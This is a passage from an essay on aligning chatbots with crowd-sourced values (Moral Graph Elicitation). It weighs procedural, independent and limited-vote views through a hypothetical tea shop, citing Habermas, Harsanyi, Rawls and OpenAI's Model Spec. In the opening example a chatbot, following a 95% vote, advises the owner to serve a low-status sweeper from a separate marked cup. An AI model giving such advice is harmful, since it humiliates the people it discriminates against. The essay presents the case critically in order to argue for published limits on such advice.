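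The designers run MGE on her question. One card, "Serving Whoever Comes In", is about noticing who is tired and who has been waiting longest. Another, "Keeping Each to His Place", lists signs that a sweeper has forgotten his station, chances to remind him of it with a marked cup and a seat outside by the drain, and the ease other customers feel once he takes the cup and the seat. In each of the country's two parties, 95% judge the second card wiser. The arrow remains even under the stricter rule, and the chatbot tells the owner to buy a marked cup.

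There are three main views of what, if anything, has gone wrong here, and each implies a different answer to whether anyone may overrule the vote.

### If nothing stands above reasoned agreement

The procedural view holds that no moral standard is higher than what people would agree to after reasoning together, so a moral filter can only be a good procedure. Huang and colleagues cite a version of this view by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and program it into machines.

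The best argument against requiring a limit from outside the vote is that somebody would have to state the higher standard, and other people could only decide whether to believe it by weighing the reasons for it, which is what the procedure was for. People who claim to speak for something higher than opinion also don't have a good record. For example, the church authorities who objected to Montaigne's view of torture were sure they had such a standard.

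The view's best defenders don't believe that whatever 95% of people approve of is right, which would make the view hard to accept. Charles Taylor, whose work MGE's designers draw on, thinks we can often show people that they are wrong by starting from what they already accept. In his essay *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he observes that even the Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on murder. They made excuses, such as that their victims weren't fully human or were a deadly threat. Someone who makes excuses accepts the rule, so we can argue with him about the excuse.

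The tea drinkers probably have excuses too. They may agree that it is wrong to humiliate a decent man for no reason, but believe that a sweeper's lips leave something on a cup that washing can't remove. If they learned that this was false and gave up the marked cup, they would count the change as a gain by their own standards. Taylor can therefore say that the vote was a mistake without appealing to any final principle. But some customers might stop believing this and still keep the marked cup because they like a world in which sweepers sit outside, and they would have no excuse left to correct.

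The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposes a stricter test. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, where anyone may speak, nobody lies or makes threats, and the outcome depends on the better argument. The size of the majority is irrelevant under this test, so a rule that makes some people drink from a marked cup is valid only if those people could agree to it too.

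Suppose a sweeper takes part and says he would rather have his own cup. As a boy, he saw his uncle beaten for drinking from another cup. Habermas can disregard this answer because it comes from fear. But suppose nobody has beaten a sweeper for fifty years, and this one has grown up thinking he is dirty. To disregard his answer too, we have to ask what he would say if he had always thought himself as good as the other customers. He would surely refuse the separate cup. But we can predict this only by imagining him as their equal, and no actual discussion has made him one.

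Habermas would reply that equality isn't an extra assumption, because anyone who argues seriously with another person already treats him as someone who is owed reasons. This is a good answer to people who argue with sweepers, but the tea-shop owner never has. She discusses the seating with her regulars and tells the sweeper where to sit, and it is hard to see what logical mistake she makes.

Someone who holds the procedural view can call the result a mistake, but only by comparing it with the agreement people might have reached under much better conditions. This makes the view closer to a belief in an outside standard than it first appears. It also means that no actual vote can show by itself that its result is right.

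### If cruelty is wrong whatever people agree

The alternative view is that the marked cup is wrong because it humiliates the sweeper. He is as humiliated when 95% of people approve as he would be if 5% did. Agreement would then be at most evidence about what is right.

This fits how people argue when they are in the minority. In 1958, an American who approved of marriage between Black and white people knew that almost everyone disagreed. He thought they were already wrong, not just that public opinion would change. If agreement made things right, he would have been wrong until enough people joined him, and they would have had no good reason to join. Proceduralists can avoid this problem by appealing to what people would agree on in ideal conditions, but then they have to explain why people would agree on it. The natural explanation is that people would see what the cup does to the sweeper.

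It is harder to say how anyone knows what is cruel. No instrument can detect cruelty, so the people who object to the cup rely on sympathy, experience and argument, as do the people who vote for it. Both may feel equally certain.

A crowd's approval is weak evidence that a practice is harmless if the crowd would probably approve even if the practice were cruel. Suppose the marked cup is equally likely to be cruel or harmless. A crowd that grew up with it might have a 95% chance of approving if it were harmless, and would probably still have about a 90% chance of approving if it were cruel. By Bayes' rule, the crowd's approval then raises the chance that the cup is harmless from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

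Now suppose a sweeper who could speak safely would have a 70% chance of complaining if the cup were cruel and a 10% chance if it were harmless. His complaint would raise the probability that the cup is cruel from 50% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or about 88%. One complaint would then be far better evidence than the approval of the whole crowd. These numbers are invented. To use the method, we need to notice who would have spoken differently if the facts had been different, which doesn't require any special moral sense.

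The tea drinkers would choose other numbers. They might say that sweepers always complain, so a complaint proves nothing. The calculation will convince only people who have already stopped despising sweepers, because the others will adjust it until it suits them. Belief in an independent standard therefore lets us explain what the 95% got wrong, but gives us no sure way to convince them.

Believing that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks also doesn't settle who should be in charge. A person can believe this and still prefer a vote to rule by whoever feels most certain, since Himmler felt certain too. Deciding what to do about the tea shop takes a further argument about who should hold power.

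### Keeping the vote and limiting it

A compromise is to keep the vote but exclude some inputs or outcomes beforehand. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this laundering preferences. He distinguishes filtering what goes into a collective decision from filtering what comes out of it, as a bill of rights does. To justify filtering inputs, he argues roughly that we count people's preferences because we respect people, so we have no reason to count a preference for treating someone as beneath respect.

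The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion, although he was a utilitarian who thought the right policy is the one that best satisfies everybody's preferences taken together. On a simple version of this theory, if enough people enjoyed watching one man suffer, their pleasure could outweigh his pain. Harsanyi avoided this by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, and others still have to count his hunger and his toothache, but they can ignore his wish to hurt people.

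In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls writes that a person who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. In his later work, he calls citizens reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation that others could accept as free and equal people, and to keep to those terms if others do. Whether a person meets this test depends on what he proposes to others, not on how he feels about them.

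The difference matters for the tea shop because most of its customers feel no malice. They are polite to sweepers who stay outside, and some leave coins for them at festivals. The table compares what the filters would do with three cards. The second card won the vote. The third is what MGE's interviewer might write for a customer who wants the marked cup, if the interviewer treats the cup as a means and leaves it out of the card. The last column is a basic right, which applies to the chatbot's advice, not to the cards.

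| Card | Harsanyi: leave out malice | Rawls: leave out terms that equals couldn't accept | Right to be served like anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a Sweeper's Shame | Removes it | Removes it | Blocks the marked cup |
| Keeping Each to His Place | Probably keeps it | Removes it | Blocks the marked cup |
| Putting Customers at Ease | Keeps it | Keeps it | Blocks the marked cup |

Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls would have reason to remove "Putting Customers at Ease", which is a good value in a tea shop. But a chatbot that followed it in this country could still recommend the marked cup, because using it puts these customers at ease. Filtering the values can't catch cruelty that the interview has already removed from the card, so for MGE, a limit on the chatbot's advice would probably protect people better than a limit on the values.

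A weakness of limits on outcomes is that somebody has to think of them. A right to equal service would rule out the marked cup but might not cover an owner who keeps sweepers waiting until their tea is cold. If the designers could remove contempt from the inputs, it would disappear from all the advice, including advice that no list of rights covered. It would be sensible to both filter the inputs and limit the outcomes, as long as nobody assumes that a clean set of cards will lead to clean advice.

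### Who sets the limit?

In the cases above, a commission of 14 people set the limit for German cars, moderators set it for the public's constitution, and OpenAI's internal reviewers set it for OpenAI. The sweeper might welcome any of these limits. But the tea drinkers could fairly ask why a small group should overrule 95% of a country. A different small group might also have insisted on the cup.

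The most promising answer is that a limit can hold people to a principle they have already accepted. In 1967, when most Americans still disapproved of interracial marriage, the US Supreme Court struck down the laws against it under an 1868 constitutional amendment that promised everyone equal protection of the laws. Prothro and Grigg's interviews suggest that people agree on principles much more easily than on particular cases. A society can adopt a principle while nobody is thinking about a particular case, and leave its application to someone who will take it literally.

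But people from the same society have to apply it. In 1883, the Supreme Court considered the same amendment, with the same wording that protected interracial couples in 1967, and upheld an Alabama law that punished them more severely than other couples for living together outside marriage. It reasoned that the law treated both partners alike. If the judges in the imaginary country also grew up refusing to share cups, they might decide that a marked cup is equal service because the tea is the same.

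It would help if the people whom the limit protects took part in writing and applying it. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution of 1950, was a Dalit and knew untouchability firsthand. The constitution abolished untouchability and forbade its practice in any form, but some tea stalls went on using separate cups for Dalits for decades because the ban was hard to enforce at every stall. A developer would find it much easier to enforce a limit on its own chatbot.

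Developers have a weak claim to set this limit themselves. Nobody elected them, and a company may find it convenient to describe a commercial decision as an ethical one. OpenAI admits it didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and it says the public is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions. That is reasonable if the highest rules protect people from serious harm, but it also means the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

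Publishing the limits makes this less worrying. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the published rules as a reference point that outsiders can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach. A sweeper who got bad advice could point to the rule that should have prevented it, or to the lack of one. He would still need to persuade the company, which is not obliged to agree.

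The designers of a vote could also let participants set the limits in an earlier round. Before seeing the tea-shop question, participants could decide what treatment a chatbot should never recommend for anyone, whatever their group. Rawls similarly asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Many tea drinkers would probably agree that nobody should be humiliated because of their birth. A panel that included sweepers could then decide whether the marked cup breaks this rule. The 95% might be furious with the result, but they would have agreed to the rule.

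### Where MGE stands

Klingefjord and colleagues write that their definition of wisdom lets them approach morality "without relying on some final justification". This is Taylor's version of the procedural view.

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" also cites Habermas, but only on how people come to see a process as legitimate. MGE would not meet his conditions for a valid norm, because participants read GPT-4's stories without ever replying to one another, and an arrow can stay in the moral graph without the agreement of anyone it harms.

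MGE already has limits from outside the vote. The interview recasts hateful statements before anyone votes, and GPT-4's training might stop it from writing some cards. Klingefjord and colleagues note that developers usually deal with users who intend harm by training models to refuse certain requests, and they see their method as a complement to laws. They seem to assume that someone else will forbid the worst things.

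The designers acknowledge that their approach isn't best suited to situations that are fundamentally about one side winning and the other losing, and they might say the tea shop is one. But somebody would have to recognise it as one. The owner and her customers see it as a question about manners, and it would look much like the homework question when it reached the designers.

MGE is therefore a form of the compromise, a vote with limits, even though its theory is procedural. But most of these limits are in prompts and in a model's training, where participants can't see them as limits or object to them. They also apply mainly to the wording of the values, where the marked cup is easiest to hide.

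Publishing a short list of things the chatbot won't recommend, regardless of the graph, would be more honest and probably more effective. The designers could also measure the list's effect by generating advice from the graph with and without it, on questions about groups that many participants dislike, and counting how often the answers differ. If the answers rarely differed, either the crowd or the model's training would already be keeping out those kinds of cruelty. If they often differed, the designers would know that the vote alone couldn't be trusted to protect those groups.
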